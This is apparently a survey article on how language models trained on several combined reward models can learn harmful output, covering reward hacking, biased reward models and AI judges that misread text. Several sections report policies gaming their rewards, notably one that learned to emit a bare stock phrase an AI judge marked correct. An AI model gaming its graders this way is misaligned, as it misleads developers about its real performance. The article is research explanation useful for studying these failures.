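# Harmful output from models trained on several reward models, when some of those reward models are biased or misread what they score

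## How several reward models train one model

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that scores a piece of text or an image in place of a human judge. Developers of chatbots and image generators use reward models late in training, when a model can already write fluently or draw plausible pictures, to teach it which of its possible outputs it should produce. One score rarely covers everything a developer cares about, so a chatbot may train on separate scores for helpfulness, safety, format and user approval. A formula merges these into a single number, and training then adjusts the model to raise that number. Each score stands in for something harder to measure, so a model can learn to earn higher scores while getting worse, sometimes dangerously, at what the scores are meant to measure.

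### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the stages of training a language model. The model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then to imitate good answers that people wrote. The last stage is reinforcement learning, where researchers call the model the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. For each prompt, the policy writes some responses, the reward models score them, and a training step adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training similarly.

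Only the score enters the training step, never the reasons behind it. Whatever the high-scoring responses have in common grows more frequent, including things nobody intended to reward. Most recipes therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and training looks for the policy π that maximises

average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where R is the reward for response y to prompt x, π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy piles probability onto responses that the starting model seldom gave. Without this penalty, Liu and colleagues explain, a policy can wander off and exploit the weak spots of an imperfect reward model. The penalty only limits distance, though. Drift toward a worse answer costs no more than an equal drift toward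 a better one.

Best-of-n sampling also uses a reward, but it leaves the policy unchanged and so avoids the compute needed for training. It draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Some developers combine this with training by keeping the best of a handful of responses and then training the policy on it.

### Why developers use several scores, and which ones

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows what can go wrong when a model is trained on a single score. The Qwen team at Alibaba trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 whenever their safety classifier labelled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. In the mode without a reasoning step, the share of answers that an outside classifier, WildGuard, labelled safe rose from 64.7% to 100%. The model achieved this by refusing far more requests, with its refusal rate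 rising from 12.9% to 96.6%.

The team then added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing. Refusals fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard still rated 98.1% of the answers as safe. A second judge, a much larger Qwen model, rated only 86.5% as safe, compared with 99.7% for the model trained on safety alone. The added rewards restored helpfulness but reduced safety, by an amount that depends on which judge is used.

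Developers draw their scores from six kinds of source. The oldest in chatbot training is the learned preference model. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns scores that make those choices likely:

P(annotator prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

When a preference model scores one response a point above another, annotators pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of two points, about 88%. Adding five points to every score would not change these percentages, so the scores of two separately trained preference models have no common zero. Meta's helpfulness model in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a preference model of this kind.

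A toxicity classifier scores a response for harmful content instead of general quality. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores answers to harmful prompts with OpenAI's Moderation API, which returns a harmfulness score between 0 and 1 for topics such as harassment, hate and violence. A reward can also come from a rule, which is simpler than a classifier. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) gives a response 1 if it contains the required fields in the right order and 0 if it does not.

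When a task has a checkable answer, a program can check it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's model family, describes test cases and rule-based verifiers for such tasks. For other tasks, DeepSeek has replaced the learned preference model with an AI judge that follows written scoring guides. The judge is the same model that is being trained, and it learns to write answers and grade them at the same time.

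User ratings are the last source. Meta trained a model to predict whether a user would put a heart emoji on a reply, which users do for roughly one message in a thousand. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards for an April 2025 update of ChatGPT.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares these sources of reward, which have different weak points. A model trained on human choices can learn to favor a confident tone or tidy formatting, because annotators tended to approve of both. An AI judge has the blind spots of the model it is built on. A program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation.

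In practice, training recipes often mix different kinds of reward. The reward in *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) has five parts: a safety score and an over-refusal score from Qwen's classifier, a check by a second language model for invented tool calls, and penalties for faulty retrieval and faulty format. DeepSeek, by contrast, now trains specialist models separately and teaches a single model to imitate them, instead of running one reinforcement learning stage on a mixture of all domains. This mostly moves the combining of rewards into the specialists' training, which still uses length penalties alongside the reward for the task.

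### Notation, and a worked group of four

Write r_1(x, y), …, r_K(x, y) for the K component rewards of a response y to a prompt x. A combining rule f turns them into one number:

R(x, y) = f(r_1(x, y), …, r_K(x, y))

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) and *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) both study this set-up. The function f that combines the rewards is usually a weighted sum, R = w_1·r_1 + … + w_K·r_K, and developers tune the weights for each project. Often one primary component scores the main goal, and auxiliary components score secondary properties such as brevity or tone.

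Some systems with several reward models use each one to score different responses, rather than adding their scores on the same response. Han and colleagues gave the helpfulness model a weight of 0.7, the safety model 0.3 and the heart-emoji model between 0 and 0.3, and each scored only responses to its own set of prompts. The weights therefore set how much each task influenced the shared policy.

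Many current systems do not train on R directly. They use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares responses to the same prompt with each other. For a group of n responses with rewards R_1 to R_n, the group-relative advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / s

where s is the group's standard deviation. *SafeGRPO* (2025) computes s by averaging the squared deviations over all n responses and taking the root, and adds a tiny constant to the denominator so that it never divides by zero.

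Suppose a user asks how to lose ten kilos in a month and the policy writes four answers. The scores below are invented. Helpfulness has a weight of 0.6 and safety has a weight of 0.4.

| Response | Helpfulness r_1 | Safety r_2 | Combined R | Advantage A | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate plan, with a warning about the target | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | +1.34 | 34% |
| Detailed crash diet | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 | +0.45 | 27% |
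| Refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | −0.45 | 22% |
| Muddled half-answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | −1.34 | 17% |

The mean is 0.50. The deviations from it are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, their squares average 0.05, and the root of that is about 0.224, which gives the advantages. (The worked numbers of Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA divide by n − 1 instead of n. The advantages here would then be ±1.16 and ±0.39, in the same order.)

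The last column comes from a toy version of the training step that Li and colleagues use in their analysis. In this version, the policy can give only these four answers, each answer starts at 25% and appears once in the group, the step size is 1, and there is no drift penalty. The step adds A/4 to the logarithm of each answer's weight, and rescaling the weights to sum to one gives the new probabilities. In a real model, answers share parameters, so changing the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers.

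Training made the crash-diet answer more likely even though it got the worst possible safety score. Its combined score only had to beat the group average, and full marks for helpfulness were enough for that. They would not have been enough under the rules in OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), where truly unsafe content earns zero however helpful it is.

Because the mean is subtracted, every advantage would have stayed the same if the safety model had scored all four responses 0.3 too high. When the rewards are combined as a weighted sum, an error in one reward model's scores changes the training step only if it differs between responses to the same prompt. If all four responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

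### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while doing worse at what developers wanted the reward to measure. Li and colleagues take their formal definition from Skalse and colleagues. In this definition, J(π) is the average measured reward of a policy π, and J_true(π) is its average on the true goal. The measured reward is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises J and lowers J_true.

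This condition is weak because it requires only that such a pair exists, whether or not training would ever move from one to the other. For several rewards, Li and colleagues use a stronger condition. Every policy that maximises the combined reward must do worse on the true goal than some policy with a lower combined reward, so perfect training would produce the problem.

Meta's heart-emoji model led to a mild case of reward hacking. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. As Han and colleagues raised the weight on predicted hearts from 0 to 0.3, the share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not finished. This is irritating but harmless. Reward hacking becomes harmful when the behaviour that earns the reward is itself harmful,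 or when it comes at the expense of safety.

### What counts as harmful

Harmful output means help with dangerous requests, demeaning or sexualised content, or the validation of a user's delusions or risky plans. The safety policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* covers much of this, including encouragement of self-harm, explicit sexual material, hate speech, stereotypes, insults, and instructions for violence, weapons, hacking and drug production. It also has a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on the setting. A developer who turns such a classifier into a reward has to decide how much reward the middle label gets. In the safety-only experiment, it got zero, the same as "unsafe".

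That policy has no category for agreeing with a false belief. OpenAI's account of the 2025 update comes closer to covering it, listing "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" among the behaviours the company had not intended. Endorsing delusions is not on OpenAI's list but belongs with those behaviours, since a reply that endorses a delusion also does harm by pleasing the user, and may contain no sentence that a toxicity classifier would flag.

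Wrong answers in mathematics and needless refusals are not harmful in this sense. Much of the experimental work on combined rewards still measures wrong answers, because they are easy to count. Such experiments can show that a mechanism exists, but showing that it also produces dangerous or degrading output requires separate evidence.

### Four faults, and what separates them from misuse

Well-meant training can produce harmful output in four ways. First, a component can be biased, meaning that a feature that should not matter systematically shifts its score. Meta's heart-emoji model, for example, gives lower scores to valid refusals because users seldom react warmly to them. Second, an input can go unrecognised, meaning that a prompt or response lies outside what a component can judge but the component scores it anyway. Wang and colleagues argue that strong optimisation tends to push the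 policy into this region. Third, components can share errors, misjudging the same response in the same direction, so that averaging their scores does not remove the error. Fourth, the combination can be bad, meaning that f ranks a worse response above a better one even though every component scores correctly, as when the weighted sum ranked the crash diet above the refusal.

More than one of these causes can affect the same system, and it is often hard to tell which from the output alone. In each case, the developer did not want the result.

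Deliberate misuse is different from reward hacking as defined above. When someone trains a model to give bomb-making instructions, or rewards it for abusing people, the reward measures exactly what that person wants. A user who tricks a finished model with a carefully built prompt is also misusing it, even if the trick works because a reward model once scored similar text wrongly. Developers have tended to test for misuse first. OpenAI has said that in spring 2025 the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.

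## Bias in a single reward model

Researchers have mostly looked for reward bias by having individual reward models score fixed texts. These audits show what a reward model would push a policy toward, but not what a trained policy would write, because the researchers did not train one.

### The matched-pair test

To test for bias, take two responses to the same prompt that differ only in a feature irrelevant to the objective, such as a pronoun or a dialect, and score both. An unbiased reward model should give them the same score. No reward model manages this for every single pair, so researchers average over many:

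b = average of [ r(x, y_A) − r(x, y_B) ]

Here y_A has the feature and y_B lacks it. If b is clearly different from zero, the reward model is biased.

Even a small b can have a large effect after training. A policy that fully maximises the reward minus the drift penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β). If two equally good responses start out equally likely, and the reward model is the only source of reward, the odds end up at exp(b/β) to 1 in favour of the response the bias favours. With a bias of 0.2 points and a β of 0.1 (invented numbers), the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so the policy writes the favoured response 88% of the time when it writes either. With a β of 0.05, it does so 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of the maximum, but it pushes in the same direction.

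Unlike bias, random error raises the score on some pairs and lowers it on others, so its average shrinks toward zero. It can still be large. In *Misaligned by Reward*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) scored identical texts twice, changing only how many texts the computer processed at once. For sentences that differed by a pronoun, this changed which version scored higher in 2% to 20% of pairs, depending on the reward model.

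A reward model can also look more biased than it is because its scores come in large units. Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured the score gap between male and female versions of sentences about various occupations. The average gap was 26.975 points for the reward model Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for ArmoRM-8B. Eurus's scores spread over a much wider range, so this difference does not make it thousands of times more biased. Counting how often each version scored higher removes the effect of units. Eurus scored the female version higher in about 65% of pairs, and ArmoRM in about 51%. When a policy trains on one reward, group-relative advantages also remove the units, because they divide by the group's standard deviation. They do not remove a bias that scores some responses in the group above others.

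A score gap sometimes reflects a preference that people actually hold. Users do give fewer hearts to refusals, so Meta's heart-emoji model may predict hearts accurately and be biased only as a measure of how good a reply is. Whether a gap counts as bias depends on what the developer wants the score to measure and whose preferences should count. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared reward models with the opinions of different demographic groups on controversial topics. The reward models matched several groups' opinions poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. If most annotators liked a stereotype, a reward model that copied them would reflect their preferences accurately but still be biased as a measure of safety.

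It is hard to change only one feature of a sentence when testing a reward model for bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared "she" with the neutral "they" in 240 sentences, and in 34 of them the swap also changed "was" to "were". One reward model, Skywork-8B, scored the neutral version higher in 76% of those 34 pairs but in only 54% of the others, so part of the apparent effect of the pronoun came from the verb.

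### Dialect: from toxicity classifiers to reward models

The best-known early case of this bias involved toxicity classifiers. In 2019, Sap and colleagues showed that human annotators, and the classifiers trained on their labels, were more likely to mark tweets as offensive if the tweets were in African American Language (AAL). AAL is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. Listeners from outside the community often hear it as rude or obscene when it is neither.

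Developers also used toxicity classifiers to make language models less toxic, which passed the classifiers' bias on to the models. Xu and colleagues found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) that this made models worse at handling minority dialects. This is likely because, when a classifier flags harmless dialect as toxic, pushing a model away from flagged text also pushes it away from the dialect. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models still made racist decisions about people based on their dialect.

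Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, looked for the same bias in 17 popular reward models. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a public benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response, and left out items that contained code. They rewrote each prompt and both responses in AAL, using ten rules that changed the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and ten that changed spellings to match pronunciation. The developers of these rules had already checked them with AAL speakers, who judged each grammar rule correct at least 91.4% of the time. Students who speak AAL rated text rewritten with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping its meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

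Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets in AAL with mainstream English versions. These pairs have no prompt, and neither text is marked as the better answer, so they could only show whether one dialect scored higher than the other.

| Test | Rule-translated text | Human-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Does the better response score higher? | Less often in AAL for all 17 reward models, significantly so for 12 | Not tested |
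| Which dialect scores higher? | Mainstream English for all 17 (effect size 0.44 to 1.03) | Mainstream English for 6, AAL for 9, neither for 2 (effect size 0.34 to −0.65) |
| Which dialect scores higher as a reply to an AAL prompt? | Mainstream English for all 17 (effect size 0.34 to 0.85) | Not tested |

The effect size is the average score difference divided by a measure of spread, so reward models with different units can be compared. Positive values in the table mean that mainstream English scored higher.

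The share of prompts for which the better response scored higher fell by 4 percentage points on average, or roughly 70 more wrong rankings per reward model. The two reward models with the largest drops lost 7 points each. Some of the new errors concerned safety. When a prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone, the reward model Matter-0.1-7B scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but scored the reply "1234" higher when the prompt and both responses were in AAL. Another reward model switched from scoring a cautious answer about blood test results higher to favoring one that cheerfully offered to read them. Other errors favored refusals. When a prompt asked where to have a sick dog put down, a third reward model scored a sympathetic answer higher in mainstream English and a flat refusal higher in AAL.

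In the PIN case, the reward model only scored the reply, although Mire and colleagues describe the case as a leak. The danger lies in training a policy on such scores. The case is also a single example from a reward model whose overall accuracy fell by one point, a drop that was not statistically significant. It illustrates a type of error but does not show how common that error is.

The accuracy seems to be lower because the reward models judge content less well when the text is in AAL. One plausible reason is that the preference data used to train them contain very little AAL, as Mire and colleagues confirmed with a dialect classifier. A flat penalty for dialect could not have caused the drop, because both responses are in AAL and would lose the same amount, so the better one would stay ahead. The drop is therefore closer to a problem with unrecognised inputs than to a bias in the matched-pair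 sense.

The results for human-written text cast doubt on the idea that reward models generally give AAL lower scores. The dialect classifier gave the rule-translated responses an AAL score of 0.10, against 0.06 for the originals. The human-written pairs scored 0.39 and 0.19, a much bigger difference in dialect. If AAL itself lowered the reward, the human-written pairs should have shown the larger gap in reward. Their gap was smaller, and for nine reward models it favoured AAL. The rule-translated text may have scored badly because it reads unnaturally, whatever the dialect. But the human-written text may be a poor test too, because tweets without prompts look nothing like the text that reward models are trained on. A useful control, which the audit did not include, would be mainstream English with the same amount of odd spelling and grammar.

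Some reward models penalise AAL, but the evidence does not support the claim that reward models do so in general. Six scored mainstream English higher than AAL on both human-written and rule-translated text, though for two of them the gap on human-written text was tiny. The models that scored human-written AAL higher are also biased, because both texts in a matched pair should get the same score. The accuracy drop was found on rule-translated text, and there is no human-written version of the test to confirm it.

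The finding that reward models steer replies toward mainstream English also rests entirely on rule-translated text. Some AAL speakers may want replies in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. For safety, the most realistic case is probably a user who writes in AAL and a chatbot that replies in mainstream English, but the audit did not measure accuracy for that combination.

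### Names of groups

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined which words reward models score highly. They gave ten highly ranked reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the vocabularies range from roughly 128,000 to 256,000 tokens.

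Words such as "love" and "freedom" scored near the top. More worryingly, the lowest-scoring tokens in one reward model included "blacks", along with slurs and words for rape and murder. In another reward model from the same developer, most of the lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of program code, but "homosexuals" scored second lowest, above only one of those fragments.

A low score here might only mean that a word is an odd answer to the question. For a human baseline, Christian and colleagues used a website where 12,515 visitors had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. Out of roughly 7,500 items, the visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The gap was almost as large for sexual topics. For example, the visitors ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th and the models ranked it 5,913th.

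This bias is probably a side effect of training for harmlessness. Names of minority groups often appear in hateful text, which annotators reject, and rarely in the responses they choose, so a reward model can learn to give the names themselves low scores. Earlier hate-speech detectors similarly raised false alarms over words such as "Muslim" and "mosque".

A further result fits this explanation. Christian and colleagues used an automated search to find one reward model's lowest-scoring short answers to two questions, one about the greatest thing ever and one about the worst. "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring answers to both. If the reward model had only linked the group with bad things, the word should have scored well on the second question. The low scores on both suggest a penalty on any mention of the group. A policy trained on this reward might avoid talking about some groups, a different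 harm from insulting them and one that a toxicity classifier would miss.

This evidence has limits. Few people ask a chatbot for one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, and a word that scores badly alone may not score badly in a sentence. The website's visitors were volunteers who do not represent the public, and they saw pictures with the items. The comparison is also between reward models and people, not between one group's name and another's, so it is not a matched-pair test.

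The reward models were least reliable at the extremes of the human rankings. Their rank correlation with people was only 0.19 among the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 lowest, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most of the reward models placed it substantially higher. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking annotators only which response is better may make reward models less sensitive to differences between bad responses, which would be a serious weakness in a score meant to keep a policy away from harm.

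### Stereotypes

Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored whole sentences, which are closer to what a chatbot writes. The first version of their paper covered five public reward models and two chat models used as scorers. A later version, retitled *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, covers 27 models and examines five strong ones in detail.

The stereotype test used 2,123 short contexts with alternative continuations. One context reads "My professor is a Hispanic man." In the stereotyped continuation he entered the country illegally, and in the other he is a legal citizen. Nothing in the context supports either, so a reward model has no good reason to score the stereotype higher. The table gives the share of pairs in which the stereotype scored higher, converted from the log-odds in the paper. A share above 50% means the stereotype usually scored higher.

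| Reward model | All pairs | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 51% | 64% | 58% | 43% | 40% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 54% | 67% | 61% | 46% | 46% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 53% | 63% | 61% | 44% | 44% |
| InternLM2-7B | 41% | 52% | 48% | 33% | 33% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 55% | 64% | 60% | 50% | 42% |

Skywork-8B's average over all pairs is almost perfectly neutral because two opposite biases cancel. It scored the stereotype higher in 64% of gender pairs but only 43% of race pairs. Someone who checked only the average would approve a reward model that pushes a policy toward sexist text. The opposite bias on race would not offset this in training, because it does not change how the reward model scores responses to a prompt about a woman's job.

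The same split appears across the strongest models in the wider set. All eight models that scored above 84 out of 100 on RewardBench scored gender stereotypes higher, while seven of them tended to score both racial and religious stereotypes lower. Higher benchmark scores were associated with less racial and religious stereotyping, but not with less gender stereotyping. A developer who switches to a higher-ranked reward model therefore cannot assume it will be less biased in every respect.

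Adjusting for length moved the scores very little, so length does not explain them. The wording around the sentences mattered more. The original test gave no instruction. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added a request to continue the text, between 13% and 23% of the individual rankings changed, and InternLM2-7B went from leaning against stereotypes overall to leaning toward them. Within gender, profession and race, however, every lean that was clearly different from zero kept its direction. The figures for religion are much less certain because they rest on only 78 pairs.

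Results for pronouns were less consistent. Skywork-8B scored the male version of a sentence higher in about 73% of pairs without an instruction and about 61% with one. Across the 27 models, some strongly favored the male version and others the female version, with no relation to their benchmark rank.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also tested scorers on 1,183 pairs of safe and unsafe responses. In the first version of the paper, the best scorer ranked the safe response higher in only 70.5% of pairs, and a reward model called Beaver did so in 14.2%. Beaver comes from a method that trains one model to score helpfulness and a separate one to score harm. If they tested the helpfulness model, its low result may reflect the need to pair it with the harm model more than a fault. The five stronger reward models in the later version got 84% to 92% of pairs right. Four of those five did worst on discrimination,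 so the average safety score hid the problem that the stereotype test was meant to detect.

### Reducing bias, and what stays behind

The most direct remedy is to change the examples that a reward model learns from. In 2024, Park and colleagues trained OffsetBias-8B on data designed to counter known biases. In tests by Ghazaryan and Dönmez, it showed no consistent lean toward either gender in the pronoun sentences. It also had the strongest lean against racial and religious stereotypes of any highly ranked reward model. These results suggest that removing some biases can help with others.

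Despite this improvement, OffsetBias-8B still scored gender stereotypes higher than their opposites. In Mire and colleagues' dialect audit of 17 reward models, its accuracy fell by 5 points in AAL, and it scored mainstream English higher on both the rule-translated and the human-written text.

Reward models that avoided stereotypes sometimes preferred irrelevant text instead. Ghazaryan and Dönmez paired each stereotyped continuation with an irrelevant one, such as a remark about a bruised knee after the sentence about the professor. OffsetBias-8B scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 69% of pairs. A policy trained on such a reward might learn to change the subject whenever a sensitive group comes up. The 69% may overstate the problem, because InternLM2-7B also scored the irrelevant sentence higher at first, but strongly preferred the stereotyped one once the prompt asked for a continuation.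 Ghazaryan and Dönmez retested five reward models this way, but not OffsetBias-8B.

Balancing the training data does not always remove a bias, even for simple features. Reward models tend to score longer responses higher, and Christian and colleagues note that this broadly persists after developers balance the lengths in the data. They describe a method called product of experts as more promising. It trains a second scorer alongside the main one to capture the effect of length, so that the main scorer is less likely to learn it. Developers must know in advance which feature to remove. This is easier for length, which is simple to identify and measure, than for a penalty on the names of certain groups, which could go unnoticed until someone checked for it.

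A reward model can also predict separate qualities before giving a final score. ArmoRM-8B predicts 19 of them, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and weighs them according to the prompt. This makes a score easier to inspect, but ArmoRM-8B still scored gender stereotypes higher in 67% of pairs. Changing the prompt takes less compute than any of these methods because it needs no new training. Elle tried to steer reward models toward the views of particular groups with prompts and found that prompting alone could not overcome the poor fit or the stereotyping.

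Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so some of its bias predates the preference data. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same language model ranked words more alike than their benchmark positions alone would predict. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) follows up on this result and traces value biases back to the underlying language model. Better preference data may hide these biases without removing them, and starting from a different language model would probably introduce different ones.

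## Inputs that a reward model cannot judge

A biased reward model may interpret a response correctly and still score it wrongly. When a reward model receives input it does not recognise, it cannot judge the text, but it still gives a score because it turns any text into a number and usually has no way to return "cannot tell". A safety score of 0.7 for a response in a language the model can barely process therefore looks the same as a 0.7 for a response in plain English.

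Comparing matched pairs of texts reveals bias, while measuring accuracy reveals which inputs a reward model cannot judge. In the dialect audit, accuracy was lower on text in African American Language (AAL). At 50% accuracy, a reward model's rankings are no better than chance. A reward model can be reliable on one kind of text and useless on another. Developers can also cause the problem by giving a prompt a faulty tag that sends it to the wrong reward model.

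### Why training finds what a random test misses

A safety classifier learns to lower its score when text contains patterns that marked harm in its training data. A harmful response with none of these patterns therefore scores about as high as harmless text. A learned preference model is less predictable and can give unfamiliar text almost any score, including one higher than it gives any ordinary answer.

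As an invented example, suppose one response in a thousand is harmful in an unfamiliar way, and the reward model scores it half a point above all the others, which score the same. A developer who reads 500 random responses has a 61% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones. Best-of-n with n = 64 would pick a harmful response for about 6% of prompts, because it picks one whenever the 64 samples include one. A policy that fully maximised the reward minus the drift penalty, with a β of 0.1, would write harmful responses about 13% of the time. If the gap were a full point, it would write them 96% of the time.

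Group-relative advantages can give a rare scoring mistake a large effect on training. If one response in a group of eight receives a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, its advantage is +2.65, while each of the others gets −0.38. When the policy cannot answer a prompt properly, the only response to receive a reward may be one that the reward model misjudged.

Training can only reinforce what a policy already writes at least occasionally, so a policy that never answers in Kazakh will not learn to exploit a reward model's failure to judge Kazakh.

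### Responses with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such failure, discovered when a training run collapsed. The policy was trained on the verdicts of an AI judge, Qwen2.5-72B, which received a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response matched the reference. The reward was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The policy had learned to write only a stock phrase of the kind that introduces a solution, and the judge consistently marked these responses correct.

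Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on five sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions. They gave each judge ten responses with no content, each a blank, a punctuation mark or an opening phrase. The table shows how often each judge marked these responses correct. The last column shows how well the judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

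| Judge | Marked correct, average | Marked correct, worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B's judgments matched people's almost as closely as GPT-4o's did, but it accepted empty responses more than four times as often. A developer who tested it only on ordinary answers would not have discovered this. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted empty responses 12.4% of the time on average, but on one set of mathematics problems it marked a blank response correct 57.7% of the time.

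Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not reliably reduce errors. This lowered the average error of Qwen2.5-72B from 67% to 51% but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 13% to 40%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better on grade-school mathematics, where Qwen2.5-72B's error fell from 88% to zero, possibly because a judge given the question works out its own answer and compares that with the reference, ignoring the response. On general reasoning questions, where responses often can't be sensibly graded without the question, the error fell only from 62% to 50%.

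Retraining helped most. Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data. The resulting model, Master-RM-7B, rejected nearly all the empty responses without losing its agreement with people. But most of the improvement over the plain Qwen2.5-7B probably came from the ordinary examples. Multi-sub RM, which was trained from the same model on those examples alone, had an average error of only 1.1%. The fragments mainly removed the remaining bad cases.

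These judges rewarded wrong answers rather than harmful ones, and they had a reference answer to compare against, which a safety judge usually lacks. The collapsed run was also easy to spot because its output was useless. The developers might have taken longer to notice if the policy had learned to produce fluent text that the judge could not assess.

### Rewording and new formats

Even ordinary text can confuse a reward model. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed items from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. Some changes wrapped the text in quotation marks or added spaces around punctuation, some imitated everyday noise such as typing errors, and others targeted code, mathematics or safety prompts. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, in many cases falling below 50%.

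An accuracy below 50% is worse than guessing, so the reward model must be relying on a cue that now favours the wrong answer. RewardBench's mathematics items contain an obvious cue, because every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the original accuracy had come from recognising the box. A reward model's benchmark rank was a poor guide to its accuracy on changed inputs. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original items was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

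As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Training minimises

average of [ (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))² ]

where s is the human rating, ỹ is a paraphrase of response y, and α, which they set to 10, decides how much consistency matters. The table compares its accuracy with that of a reward model trained without the second term.

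| Category | Standard, original text | Standard, changed text | Paraphrase-trained, original text | Paraphrase-trained, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases improved accuracy on changed text in every category except safety, the one most relevant to harmful output. On safety, the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate than the standard model on both the original and the changed text. Its accuracy fell less when the text changed, but only because it started lower. Wu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training data, which contain no explicit safety examples. Consistency alone does not show that a reward model judges well, because a model that gave every text the same score would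 be perfectly consistent.

The paraphrase-trained reward model was still the better one to optimise against. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, either to use directly or to train on. Another language model preferred the paraphrase-trained model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. These comparisons measured general quality, so they could hide a decline in safety.

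### Other languages

Gureja and colleagues translated RewardBench into 22 languages to create M-RewardBench and found that reward models were less accurate outside English. *mR3* (2025) describes this as a continuing weakness, though more recent reward models have reduced it. In *CroCo* (2026), Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B outperformed the models Gureja and colleagues had tested.

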